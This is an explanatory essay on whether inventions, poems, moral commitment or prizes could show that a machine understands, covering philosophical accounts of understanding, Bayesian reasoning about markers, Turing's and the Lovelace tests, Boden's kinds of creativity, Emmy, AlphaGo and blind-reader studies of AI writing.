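# Would inventions, moral commitment or prizes show that a machine understands?

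## Understanding, and what counts as evidence of it

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists all study whether a computer system can understand the things it deals with, and how anyone could tell. These questions are old, but large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text of their own) have made them pressing. Such models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports this result but calls what it reveals about the models' cognition "highly disputed".

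When asked what would change their minds, many people who doubt that machines understand name an achievement. *Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) quotes the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who in 1949 wanted a machine to write a sonnet or a concerto out of felt emotion. The book *Intelligence is not Artificial* discusses a biomedical discovery worthy of the Nobel Prize, then offers a "kinder challenge", an invention for which a patent office would accept the application. Others look for a machine that keeps to a moral value when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

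Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put a question of this kind to the physicist David Deutsch in Berlin on 24 September 2025, according to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Altman imagined that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would join quantum mechanics to Einstein's account of gravitation. The model could also explain how it did so and why it chose that problem, though it "still just looked like a language model output", as Windows Central quotes him in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...* Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, which is not quite the same thing as understanding. His reasons, reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, have more to do with the model's story than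 with the physics. He holds that human thinking is primarily a matter of choosing motivations, and that people show they are general intelligences by telling how they chose. So he would presumably have been less impressed by a correct theory without such a story.

Nobody can see understanding directly, so a sceptic who asks for an achievement as evidence of it needs an argument linking the two. That argument will depend on what understanding is.

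### Accounts of understanding

A person can know that it is raining by looking outside, without knowing why. Understanding also requires a grasp of connections, which on one common view are relations of dependence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. This suggests a working definition: to understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on one another, well enough to say what else would change if one part did.

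Ordinary understanding is often easy. Somebody who sees that the tumble-dryer has stopped because it is unplugged understands why it has stopped. But the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Many people feel sure that they know how a helicopter gets its lift and turn out to be badly wrong, and the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

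Philosophers disagree about what else understanding takes. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort the options for machines into two core accounts and two optional requirements. They want people who claim that a system S understands a target T to state which option they are using, and they do not defend any one option themselves.

Model-based accounts locate understanding in a system's internals, such as representations or algorithms that mirror the structure of the target. In one example of this approach that Chen and colleagues cite, researchers trained a language model on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and used probes to recover the state of the board from the model's internal activity. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose a graded version. A model has conceptual understanding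 when it links the many appearances of a thing to a single internal feature. It understands the state of the world when it learns factual connections between such features and tracks how they change. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. The usual worry about model-based accounts is that a system might have the right structure but not use it. If a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but the student commonly misapplied it, few teachers would say he understood it.

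Ability-based accounts hold that understanding is the ability to do certain things, such as make predictions, solve problems and answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation, becomes such an account if one takes understanding to consist in passing it. It is difficult to infer a general ability from a finite number of performances, and performance can also overstate ability. Chen and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a developer optimises a system for a particular test, that test can no longer serve as evidence of the system's ability.

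One can add to either core account a requirement about causal history, which Chen and colleagues call etiological. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient named Alex, and a second Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who says it understands only the first Alex is relying on history, because nothing else differs. The requirement comes up most often in discussions of language. In *Meaningful*, a parable from the blog Slate Star Codex, two children read an AI's sentence about boys splashing water. The first is impressed that the AI knows that water splashes and makes people wet. The second does not dispute this, but replies that the AI has only relationships between words, none of which connects to reality. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, argues similarly in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that genuine understanding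 requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Some philosophers answer that the AI's words are connected to reality through the people who wrote the training text, at least some of whom had interacted with the things they wrote about.

The other optional requirement is phenomenological, meaning that the system must have certain experiences. This is plausible for understanding some subjects. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," means that the girl has not yet experienced it, and empathy with a grieving person may well require some acquaintance with grief. The requirement seems much less natural for understanding falling bodies or patent law. It is also hard to apply, since researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience.

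It can also be hard to tell which system an achievement is evidence about. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system on its own, the same system with tools or instructions at hand, and a distributed whole that includes the person who writes the prompts. If an engineer and a chatbot invent a device together, the pair may understand it even though the chatbot alone does not. The same care is needed about what is understood, because designing a good valve is evidence that a machine understands valves but weaker evidence that it understands engineering in general.

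### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues show why the choice of account matters by comparing two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. On the same test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the items correctly and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air friction, which affected the observations in LOOK-UP's table.

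Two imaginary scientists disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because he thinks performance on the benchmark is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because she treats the scores as indirect evidence and cares about what each program has inside. They agree on every fact about the two programs, but differ over whether performance constitutes understanding, wholly or partly, or is only evidence of it, as a fever is evidence of an infection.

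New cases help to settle the matter. If the table only has entries for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for a fall of 1.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 11 metres. To cover falls on the Moon, where g is about 1.6, a programmer would have to change one number in EQUATION but would need new measurements for LOOK-UP. EQUATION contains the dependence of distance on time and gravity, which is the important part by the working definition above, so LOOK-UP's seven-point lead in the scores is misleading as evidence of understanding.

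A model-based account therefore favours EQUATION. An ability-based account favours LOOK-UP if only the score on this assessment counts, and EQUATION if the ability has to extend to new cases, which is how most AI researchers treat their tests in practice. Causal history makes the comparison a little less clear. If somebody filled the table by timing real falls, LOOK-UP has a direct tie to falling objects on Earth, but the tie is too narrow to support any claim that it understands gravity. The requirement about experience does not clearly favour either system. Two famous thought experiments, John Searle's Chinese Room and Ned Block's look-up machine, also rely on the contrast between retrieving an answer and working it out.

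Something close to LOOK-UP exists. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and the Harvard Gazette reports that it gave accurate routes 99% of the time. When the team reconstructed the map that those routes implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal travel through the street grid. A passenger who inferred from the accurate routes that the model had a coherent map of the city would have been wrong.

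The achievements that sceptics name are mostly single performances, such as a sonnet or a patent, and it is hard to find an account of understanding on which one performance is enough. Even if understanding is an ability, it is a general one, and a single success is only a sample of it. A sonnet or a patent can therefore only be evidence of understanding, and the strength of that evidence may depend on who or what produced it. A high score on the bar exam is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because people who score well tend to have relevant knowledge and experience. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the top 10% with no legal experience. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state that a test made for people is a valid test of a machine only if the machine misunderstands things in the ways that people do. They found that language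 models often fail this condition, answering correctly and then making mistakes that fit no human interpretation of the concept.

### Intelligence, consciousness and moral status

Discussions of machine understanding easily turn into discussions of three related subjects. One is intelligence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) treats it as a bundle of properties that come in degrees, including understanding, learning, planning and the efficient use of resources. A system can be strong in some of these and weak in others. Current systems solve research-level mathematics problems, for example, but have also ranked 9.11 as greater than 9.9. This unevenness is a reason to be careful with Deutsch's answer to Altman. A theory of quantum gravity could be excellent evidence that the system that produced it understood gravity, without settling whether that system was generally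 intelligent.

Consciousness is subjective experience. To find out whether people think understanding requires it, Goldstein and Stanovsky imagine Z, a chatbot that excels on every possible language test, seemingly without experiencing anything. People who say that Z understands hold a functional definition, on which a system understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. Those who disagree think consciousness is also needed. This limits what markers of understanding can show, because no further test score could persuade someone who requires consciousness and is sure that Z feels nothing. A weakness of the functional definition is that its expert standard excludes partial understanding, such as that of a learner who understands a good deal or a dryer's owner who understands only about the plug.

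On most of the accounts above, understanding and consciousness can exist without each other. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) write in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that the same is true of intelligence and consciousness, at least in principle. They add that the features which theories of consciousness pick out overlap closely with those that general intelligence needs. If they are right about the overlap, evidence for either intelligence or consciousness may be some evidence for the other, even though the two are not the same.

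Moral status is a separate matter. A moral patient is an entity whose interests and suffering others must take into account, and consciousness is the usual basis for that status. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) write in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* that a system with conscious experiences is likely to deserve moral consideration for its own sake. Understanding bears on moral status only through its connection to consciousness. If the definition of understanding includes experience, any proof that a machine understands also raises the question of what it is owed morally. But a machine could understand all of contract law in a purely functional sense without being owed any moral consideration.

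### How far an achievement should move an opinion

A marker is an observable performance proposed as evidence that a system understands. A marker is sufficient if only systems that understand ever meet it, so one success shows that a machine understands. It is necessary if every system that understands meets it, so one failure shows that a machine does not. Real markers are rarely either. Shiller and colleagues faced the same problem with consciousness and judged it premature to treat any observable indicator as necessary or sufficient. In their model, each indicator raises or lowers the probability that a system is conscious.

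The same approach works for understanding. Let U stand for "the system understands the target" and E for "the system produces the achievement". What matters when E occurs is the likelihood ratio:

P(E | U) / P(E | not U)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the achievement if the system understands, divided by its probability if the system does not. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds, the odds we assigned to the system understanding before seeing any evidence, gives the updated odds.

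Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a system has a 0.2 probability of understanding. The marker is a worthwhile invention, which a system produces with probability 0.01 if it understands and 0.001 if it does not, a ratio of 10. Of 10,000 such systems, 2,000 would understand. Twenty of those would produce an invention, as would eight of the other 8,000. Since 20 of the 28 inventors understand, seeing an invention raises the probability from 0.2 to 20/28, or about 0.71. Of the 9,972 systems that invented nothing, 1,980 understand, so seeing no invention lowers the probability only slightly, to about 0.199.

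Next suppose that systems without understanding invent nearly as often, with probability 0.009. Then 72 of the 8,000 produce an invention, along with the same 20 that understand, so seeing an invention raises the probability of understanding only to 20/92, or about 0.22. The invention may be just as good as before, but it provides little evidence of understanding because a system without understanding could easily have produced it.

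For comparison, the table also includes a simpler marker, a correct answer to a basic question about what would happen if one part of a device changed. Its figures are invented too.

| Marker | Probability with understanding | Probability without | Likelihood ratio | After seeing it | After not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention, rare without understanding | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.199 |
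| Invention, nearly as common without it | 0.01 | 0.009 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.200 |
| Correct answer to a simple question | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Nobody knows the true figures for any real machine, and the results can vary widely with the inputs. When Chandaria and colleagues applied a more elaborate model of this kind to consciousness in current language models, different assumptions gave answers from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. The arithmetic is still useful for separating two complaints that people often treat as one.

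A marker is too weak, like the second invention in the table, when its likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning that systems without understanding could meet it about as easily as systems with it. This can be hard to spot in advance, because the ratio's denominator depends on every way of meeting the marker without understanding, and the people who design a test may not think of them all. In 2012 three computer scientists proposed the Winograd schema challenge, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, and believed that a machine could not answer them by searching the web. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, little better than guessing. Within a few years language models reached about 97% on one such set, roughly the human level. But as Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* recounts, many of the questions allowed a shortcut. If a sports car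 passed a mail truck because "it" was going faster, a model can choose the car merely because "sports car" and "fast" tend to occur together in English. Anyone who had taken a high score as strong evidence in 2012 had good reason to discount it later. Discounting a success in this way can look like moving the goalposts, a habit that Goldstein and Stanovsky trace through chess and Go, but it is legitimate when somebody has found a new way to succeed without understanding, and much less so when all that has changed is that a machine has succeeded.

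How large a likelihood ratio must be to convince someone that a machine understands depends on how probable they thought it was beforehand. The first invention, with its ratio of 10, raises one person's probability from 0.2 to 0.71, but raises a firm sceptic's from 0.01 to only about 0.09. The two could agree on how strong the evidence is and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the machine understands.

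A marker is too demanding when most beings that understand would fail to meet it, meaning that P(E | U) is below one half. Both inventions in the table are far below that. Failing to meet a marker multiplies the odds on understanding by (1 − P(E | U)) / (1 − P(E | not U)), which is at least 1 − P(E | U) because the denominator cannot exceed 1. For the inventions this minimum is at least 0.99, so a failure to invent lowers the odds by at most one hundredth of their value, whatever the value of P(E | not U). By contrast, a right answer to the simple question is modest evidence of understanding, and a wrong one lowers the probability of understanding from 0.2 to about 0.02.

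A marker can therefore be much too demanding as a requirement for understanding and still be informative when a system meets it, as the first invention is. A sceptic who says "show me an invention and I will reconsider" may be reasonable. But it doesn't follow that a system that has invented nothing doesn't understand. By that reasoning, nearly everyone who has worked out why a dryer stopped would lack understanding too, because they have invented nothing either.

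## Poems, music and the demand for originality

The demand for an original work is the oldest that sceptics have made of machines, and it predates electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do (text reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology).

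She meant this as a caution against exaggerated hopes, but she did expect some novelty from the engine. People could invent arbitrary laws for a series of numbers, for instance, and obtain results they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than an amusement. The engine could therefore print numbers that nobody had ever seen, but she denied that it would originate anything.

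Originality bears on understanding because it affects who should get credit for a machine's output. If a programmer put in everything that comes out of the machine, a clever output is evidence that the programmer understands the subject. An output that originated with the machine would be harder to credit to the programmer.

### Jefferson's sonnet

*Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* (Crosthwaite, 2011) dates Geoffrey Jefferson's demand for a sonnet or a concerto to a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949. Jefferson would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote such a work "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it. He was asking for a work, a particular cause of the work, and knowledge of having made it, and a machine could supply one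 of these without the others.

A poem alone proves little about whether the machine that wrote it understands anything. Henri Maillardet built a clockwork figure in about 1805, and a museum in Philadelphia received it in pieces in 1928. As Crosthwaite recounts, an engineer repaired it and gave it a fountain pen, and it wrote out three poems, signing the last one in French as the work of Maillardet's automaton. The signature was true, but Maillardet had set the text in the mechanism beforehand, so nobody would credit the figure with composing the poems or knowing anything about them.

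Jefferson wanted the work to be caused by thoughts as well as emotions, and the thoughts matter more for understanding. A poet may reject a word because it has a syllable too many or makes a mourner sound cheerful. Such a choice isn't random, and the poet can make it without feeling anything in particular. But it requires grasping how the word affects the rest of the poem, which is understanding in the working sense of the previous section. Anyone who also insists on felt emotion is adding the requirement about experience, and a poem can't show whether that requirement is met.

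Knowing that one wrote a poem is also different from understanding it. Someone who has forgotten writing a sonnet may still be able to explain every line.

### Turing's replies

The mathematician Alan Turing responded to Jefferson's lecture, which the British Medical Journal had printed as *The mind of mechanical man* (1949), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He quoted the passage about the sonnet and replied that, taken strictly, it made the question of whether machines think unanswerable. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. People instead follow what Turing called the polite convention that everyone thinks.

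He then proposed a more practical test, an oral examination like those teachers use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it by rote. In his example the machine has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

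The examination closely fits the working definition of understanding, because each question changes one part of the poem and asks what else would change with it. Replacing "summer's" with "spring" damages the metre, while "winter's" keeps the metre but spoils the compliment. A machine that had only stored a sonnet could not answer these questions. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signals of feeling as "an easy contrivance", but Turing thought he would not say the same of answers this good and this sustained.

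Turing's exact questions would be useless today because Shakespeare's line and Turing's dialogue about it are both widely available in the kind of text language models learn from. An examiner would need a new sonnet and new questions. The examination also would not satisfy someone who requires a machine to feel emotion, but Turing expected most such people to give up that requirement once they saw that it also left them unable to say whether other people think.

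Turing also listed things that critics said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, using words properly and doing "something really new". He suspected that the critics were generalising from the machines they had met, which were ugly and built for narrow purposes. He said that English children reason in the same way when they decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

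He also noticed that these critics are seldom impressed when somebody describes a method by which a machine could do one of the things on the list, because they find the method "rather base". That reaction is sometimes fair, as it was with the shortcuts in the Winograd questions. But any method has to work somehow, and it isn't a shortcut just because an engineer can describe it.

Turing answered several versions of Lovelace's objection. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines she knew about without ruling out others. He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Others claimed that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he replied that machines frequently surprised him, largely because he had been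 hasty and wrong in calculating what they would do. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. People can know exactly what they have ordered a machine to do without knowing what will result.

Turing's report that machines surprised him is a good answer to anyone who infers from "we gave the orders" that "we knew the result", but it gives less support to the claim that the machine was original. His surprises came from his own slipshod arithmetic, and a pair of dice can surprise people too. He expected critics to object that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine, and replied that being surprised takes such an act whether the cause is a man, a book or a machine. This is true, but it makes surprise poor evidence about any of them.

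### Two Lovelace tests

Half a century later, the computer scientists Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), they complained that Turing's imitation game had encouraged programmers to build systems that trick people. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had faced that temptation themselves when they built BRUTUS, a program that wrote stories of up to 500 words about betrayal. Crosthwaite reports that they chose betrayal because they thought they could set it out logically, unlike love or regret.

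Their Lovelace Test concerns a machine *a*, its designer *h* and an output *o*. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives the conditions as follows. The machine passes if and only if:

1. *a* outputs *o*;
2. *a* produced *o* by processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error;
3. *h*, or someone with *h*'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

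The output may be anything, such as an idea, a novel or a piece of music, although Vice adds that the designers must not have engineered the machine to produce it. Requiring the machine to be able to repeat the result sensibly excludes luck.

Riedl reports the criticism that no machine could ever meet the requirement that its designer be unable to explain its output, because anybody with the resources to build the machine could also explain the output, given enough time. Even with a system that learns, the designer could work out which data had led to the output. But the requirement can also look far too easy to meet. Engineers who train large neural networks usually cannot say in detail how a network arrived at a particular answer, so on a loose reading of "explain" almost any sentence from a chatbot would meet it.

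In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an interviewer asked Bringsjord whether any machine had passed the test. Bringsjord conceded that defenders of such systems could point out that they are black boxes, but he answered that the tasks were too simple to count. People know what function a lane-keeping car has to compute, even if they can't follow how the car came to approximate it, but they don't know what function a machine would have to compute to write a good novel. He named Flannery O'Connor's *The Violent Bear It Away*, which within two or three sentences makes the reader feel what a character feels, and said that nobody has an algorithm for producing sentences like hers. A machine that wrote a novel "of the right sort" would get his attention, provided that checks ruled out stored passages from some author he hadn't read.

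This demand is reasonable, but it changes the test. Whether people know a procedure for the task now matters more than whether the designer understands this particular machine.

It was never clear why the designer's ignorance should count in the machine's favour. Suppose a program writes a sonnet, and its designer cannot explain how until she finds the mechanism a few days later. The program first passes the test and then fails it without having changed, so the test cannot be measuring a property of the program. A full account of a poet's brain would not show that the poet had understood nothing, either. EQUATION, the program that calculates how far things fall, is completely transparent, yet it has a better claim to understand falling than a table of measurements does.

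A designer's failure to explain her machine's work can rule out one rival explanation, that she put the work there herself. This mattered for BRUTUS, whose designers had spent eight years programming it with knowledge of how stories go, but it matters less for a language model. Its designers did not write its poems, but somebody else may have written something very similar in the training text, and the designers may not know.

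Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, doesn't involve the machine's designer. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints expressible in ordinary language. The machine has to produce a work of that type that meets every constraint to the evaluator's satisfaction. A referee who knows the type of work vetoes any combination that would be unrealistic for an average human. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens carry off the boy and the girl has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. The work doesn't have to be beautiful, only as good as an unskilled person could manage.

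Riedl also proposed a score. Each evaluator *i* starts with one constraint and adds another in each new round until the machine fails, in round *nᵢ*. The score is the average over the set *H* of evaluators:

Σ *nᵢ* / |*H*|

If a machine is tested by three evaluators and fails in rounds 4, 6 and 8, its score is the mean, 6. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but it includes the failed rounds, so the machine has passed five on average. There is no passing mark, so the score can be used to compare machines but not to classify any of them as intelligent.

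The referee makes a large difference to what a result means. Most people can write a clumsy story about a talking cat, so a system that understood people and stories about as well as they do should be able to write one too, and failure would be informative. Success is harder to interpret. In 2014 Riedl wrote that no existing story generator passed, whereas a present-day chatbot can write the cat story in seconds. The constraints make it very unlikely that the chatbot retrieved a stored story, as a look-up machine would, but it may have learned how stories usually run and fitted the required items into the usual places. An evaluator can test for this by choosing constraints that depend on each other. For example, if the girl cannot hear the cat, she needs some other way to get its advice, and a story that omits this would suggest that the system is fitting items into a familiar pattern.

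### New to whom, and in what way

Neither test specifies how new a work has to be. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them, which she calls psychologically creative, from the subset that are new in all of history, which she calls historically creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) illustrates this with calculus. Even if Leibniz got there first, Newton's calculus was creative because it was new to Newton.

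For judging understanding, whether an idea is new to its maker matters more than whether it is new to history. Newness to history depends on what other people happened to do, which has no bearing on how well the maker grasped the idea. But newness to the maker is harder to establish for a language model, which has learned from more text than anyone could read. A search may show that no one has published a given poem before, but it won't show whether the training text already contained the poem's central comparison in other words. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argues that originality depends on how an idea came about. She counts Newton's discovery as original because he did not get it from Leibniz.

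Boden also divides creativity into three kinds by the process behind it:

- **Combinatorial** creativity puts old ideas together in new ways. Adding wings to a horse gives Pegasus, and Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Dickens did this when he piled up adjectives to describe Scrooge, as English grammar had always allowed.
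- **Transformational** creativity changes the rules themselves. Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key, and Lobachevsky dropped one of Euclid's axioms.

What a maker can do with a new idea is better evidence of understanding than the kind of creativity involved. Transformational creativity is not necessarily the best evidence, since any program can delete a rule at random. Lobachevsky's achievement was working out what followed from changing a rule of geometry, including that the angles of a triangle no longer add up to 180 degrees. Combinations of ideas also differ in how much understanding they require. Imagining a winged horse takes little understanding of horses or wings, but the comparison between an atom and the solar system is useful only to someone who can say which features carry over and which do not.

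### Does creativity need intentions?

Some philosophers think no output could make a machine creative, because creativity requires an agent who meant to do something. Berys Gaut imagines someone in a studio who accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. This person has not been creative, and neither has a tree that grows an elegant canopy. Paul and Stokes argue in *Attributing Creativity* that a thing counts as creative only if the right sort of process produced it, and they observe that calling a sunset creative would seem to be nonsense.

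Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, a preprint that rejects the requirement, trace it mainly to the idea that "creative" is a word of praise. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To call someone creative is to praise them.
2. Praise is appropriate only for those who are responsible for what they did.
3. Nobody is responsible, in the relevant sense, for a result that did not come from their intentional action.
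4. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music on request, do not act intentionally.
5. So these systems are not creative.

In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul apply the idea to pictures that an image generator made on request, such as a still life "in ethereal blue". They think people are right to be reluctant to call such work creative, however beautiful, because creativity expresses agency.

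Several of the steps are open to doubt. People admire a singer's natural voice, though she is hardly responsible for it, and calling accounting "creative" is rarely praise. The third step also needs care, because creative people often do not foresee what they will make. Kronfeldner and Gaut both hold that creativity needs some spontaneity. Someone who knew the exact result in advance would have nothing left to create. So the intention has to be loose, such as the intention to write a poem about winter, and a looser requirement is easier for a machine to meet.

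Pearson and colleagues accept the fourth step, arguing that AI systems appear unable to represent or desire their outputs before producing them. The claim about representation now looks too strong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku often had candidate rhyme words active internally before it began the second line of a rhyming couplet. When they suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. The model was representing something about the end of the line in advance, though this falls well short of the conscious desire to write a poem that defenders of the requirement usually have in mind.

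Pearson and colleagues mainly reply that intentions are evidence of creativity, not a condition of it. On their view, to call something creative is to infer that its internal organisation enables it to produce new, valuable and surprising things, in other circumstances as well as this one. This handles Gaut's spilled paint well. Someone who knocked over the paints a hundred times would make a mess at least ninety-nine times, so the accident shows no such ability, and we can explain this without mentioning intentions. Their other evidence is weaker. The phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, and in online news too. As they admit, some of those uses may come from people denying that AI is creative, and the phrase can also just mean AI for creative work.

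Sean Dorrance Kelly, a philosopher at Harvard, bases his argument more on society than on intentions. In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), he says that Schoenberg counts as a great innovator because people could find in his music a vision of how the world should be. A machine might produce equally strange notes, he argues, but they would not amount to such a vision unless the machine shared in human life. Kelly is probably right that this kind of greatness needs a community to recognise it. But that makes it a poor marker of understanding, because a composer whom everybody ignores may understand music as well as one who changes its history.

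Even if one of these arguments against creative machines succeeds, it doesn't follow that machines understand nothing. A teacher may understand the sonnet thoroughly and never write one. Gaut holds that creativity requires understanding, among other things, which makes it hard for sceptics to use creativity as a marker of understanding. If he is right, nobody can establish that a machine's poem is creative in the full sense without first establishing that the machine understands, and then the poem is no longer needed as evidence. A sceptic who asks for a creative work must mean one that people can recognise without first deciding whether the machine understands, such as a work that is new, good and not copied.

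### Cope's mazurkas and AlphaGo's move

In the early 1980s the composer David Cope began to write a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or Emmy. It broke a composer's pieces into fragments, analysed the role of each, and recombined them into new pieces in the same style. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program would have to make its own way through the world and feel what happened to it before it could write music of real beauty. He later played one of Emmy's mazurkas in the style of Chopin and found it disturbingly good. When he presented an Emmy mazurka alongside one by Chopin at the Eastman School of Music, many of the trained musicians in the audience thought Emmy's was the real one.

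Hofstadter wondered whether Chopin's music, or music in general, was shallower than he had thought, rather than concluding that Emmy had lived and suffered. He had believed that a moving mazurka was almost impossible without a mind like Chopin's behind it. Emmy showed him that it was possible, so a moving mazurka became much weaker evidence of such a mind. He was justified in revising his view because Cope could describe how Emmy produced its music without one. Emmy's fragments came from Chopin, who had already solved many of the problems of how one phrase should lead to another.

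Emmy meets some of these standards and fails others. It fails the original Lovelace Test because Cope could explain its method, and it fails Jefferson's because, as far as anyone can tell, it felt nothing. It does rather well by the standard of Pearson and colleagues, since it could produce one acceptable piece after another. Bringsjord told Mind Matters that Cope would call a machine creative if it solved problems in ways that surprise people, but Bringsjord absolutely rejects that view. As for understanding, the program did keep track of some dependencies within a style, so calling it a mere shuffler of fragments is a little unfair. But it could not have told Turing's examiner why a cadence came where it did.

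A move by AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, raises the question of originality. In March 2016 AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many of the experts watching. By the program's own estimate, there was about one chance in ten thousand that a human would have played it. The move turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

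Bringsjord argues that Go is in principle an easy game, because a known search procedure would play it perfectly with enough time and energy, and so a mysterious move "really doesn't count". This seems hasty, because nobody can carry out that search, and AlphaGo did not either. It judged positions by patterns it had learned, first from human games and then from games against itself, and looked ahead along a small number of promising lines. In *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher of science Marta Halina compares AlphaGo with animals that solve problems. She argues that its way of looking ahead is a form of mental scenario building, one important part of creative problem solving. But AlphaGo lacks another part, the ability to apply its skill in different domains.

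Halina's verdict fits the working definition. A program that works out how a position would develop after different moves is tracking what depends on what, which is some reason to say that it understands positions in Go. This is no reason to say that it understands games in general, let alone anything outside them. Move 37 adds little to the evidence, because AlphaGo found it by the same process that produced its ordinary moves. The evidence is AlphaGo's whole record of strong play in new positions.

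### What blind readers prefer

People may mark a poem down if they know a machine wrote it, so researchers have asked readers to judge without knowing. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery did this in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They gave each of 1,634 participants ten poems, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in that poet's style. The researchers used the first poems the model produced rather than picking the best. Participants correctly identified whether a human or a machine had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They were more likely to think a human had written a poem when it was the machine's than when it was the real poet's.

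In a second experiment, with 696 other participants, readers rated the machine's poems higher than the human poets' poems for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. They gave poems lower ratings when told that a machine had written them. Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were easier to follow. Most participants did not read poetry regularly, and some seem to have mistaken the difficulty of the human poets' poems for a machine's incoherence.

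Expert readers' preference between human and AI writing can depend on how the model was trained. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had writers with graduate training in creative writing compete against leading AI models. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 expert and lay readers compared them in pairs without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing for quality (odds ratio 0.13, where 1 means no preference). After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an individual author's complete works, the experts leaned towards its writing for quality (1.87) and strongly preferred it for faithfulness to the author's style (8.16).

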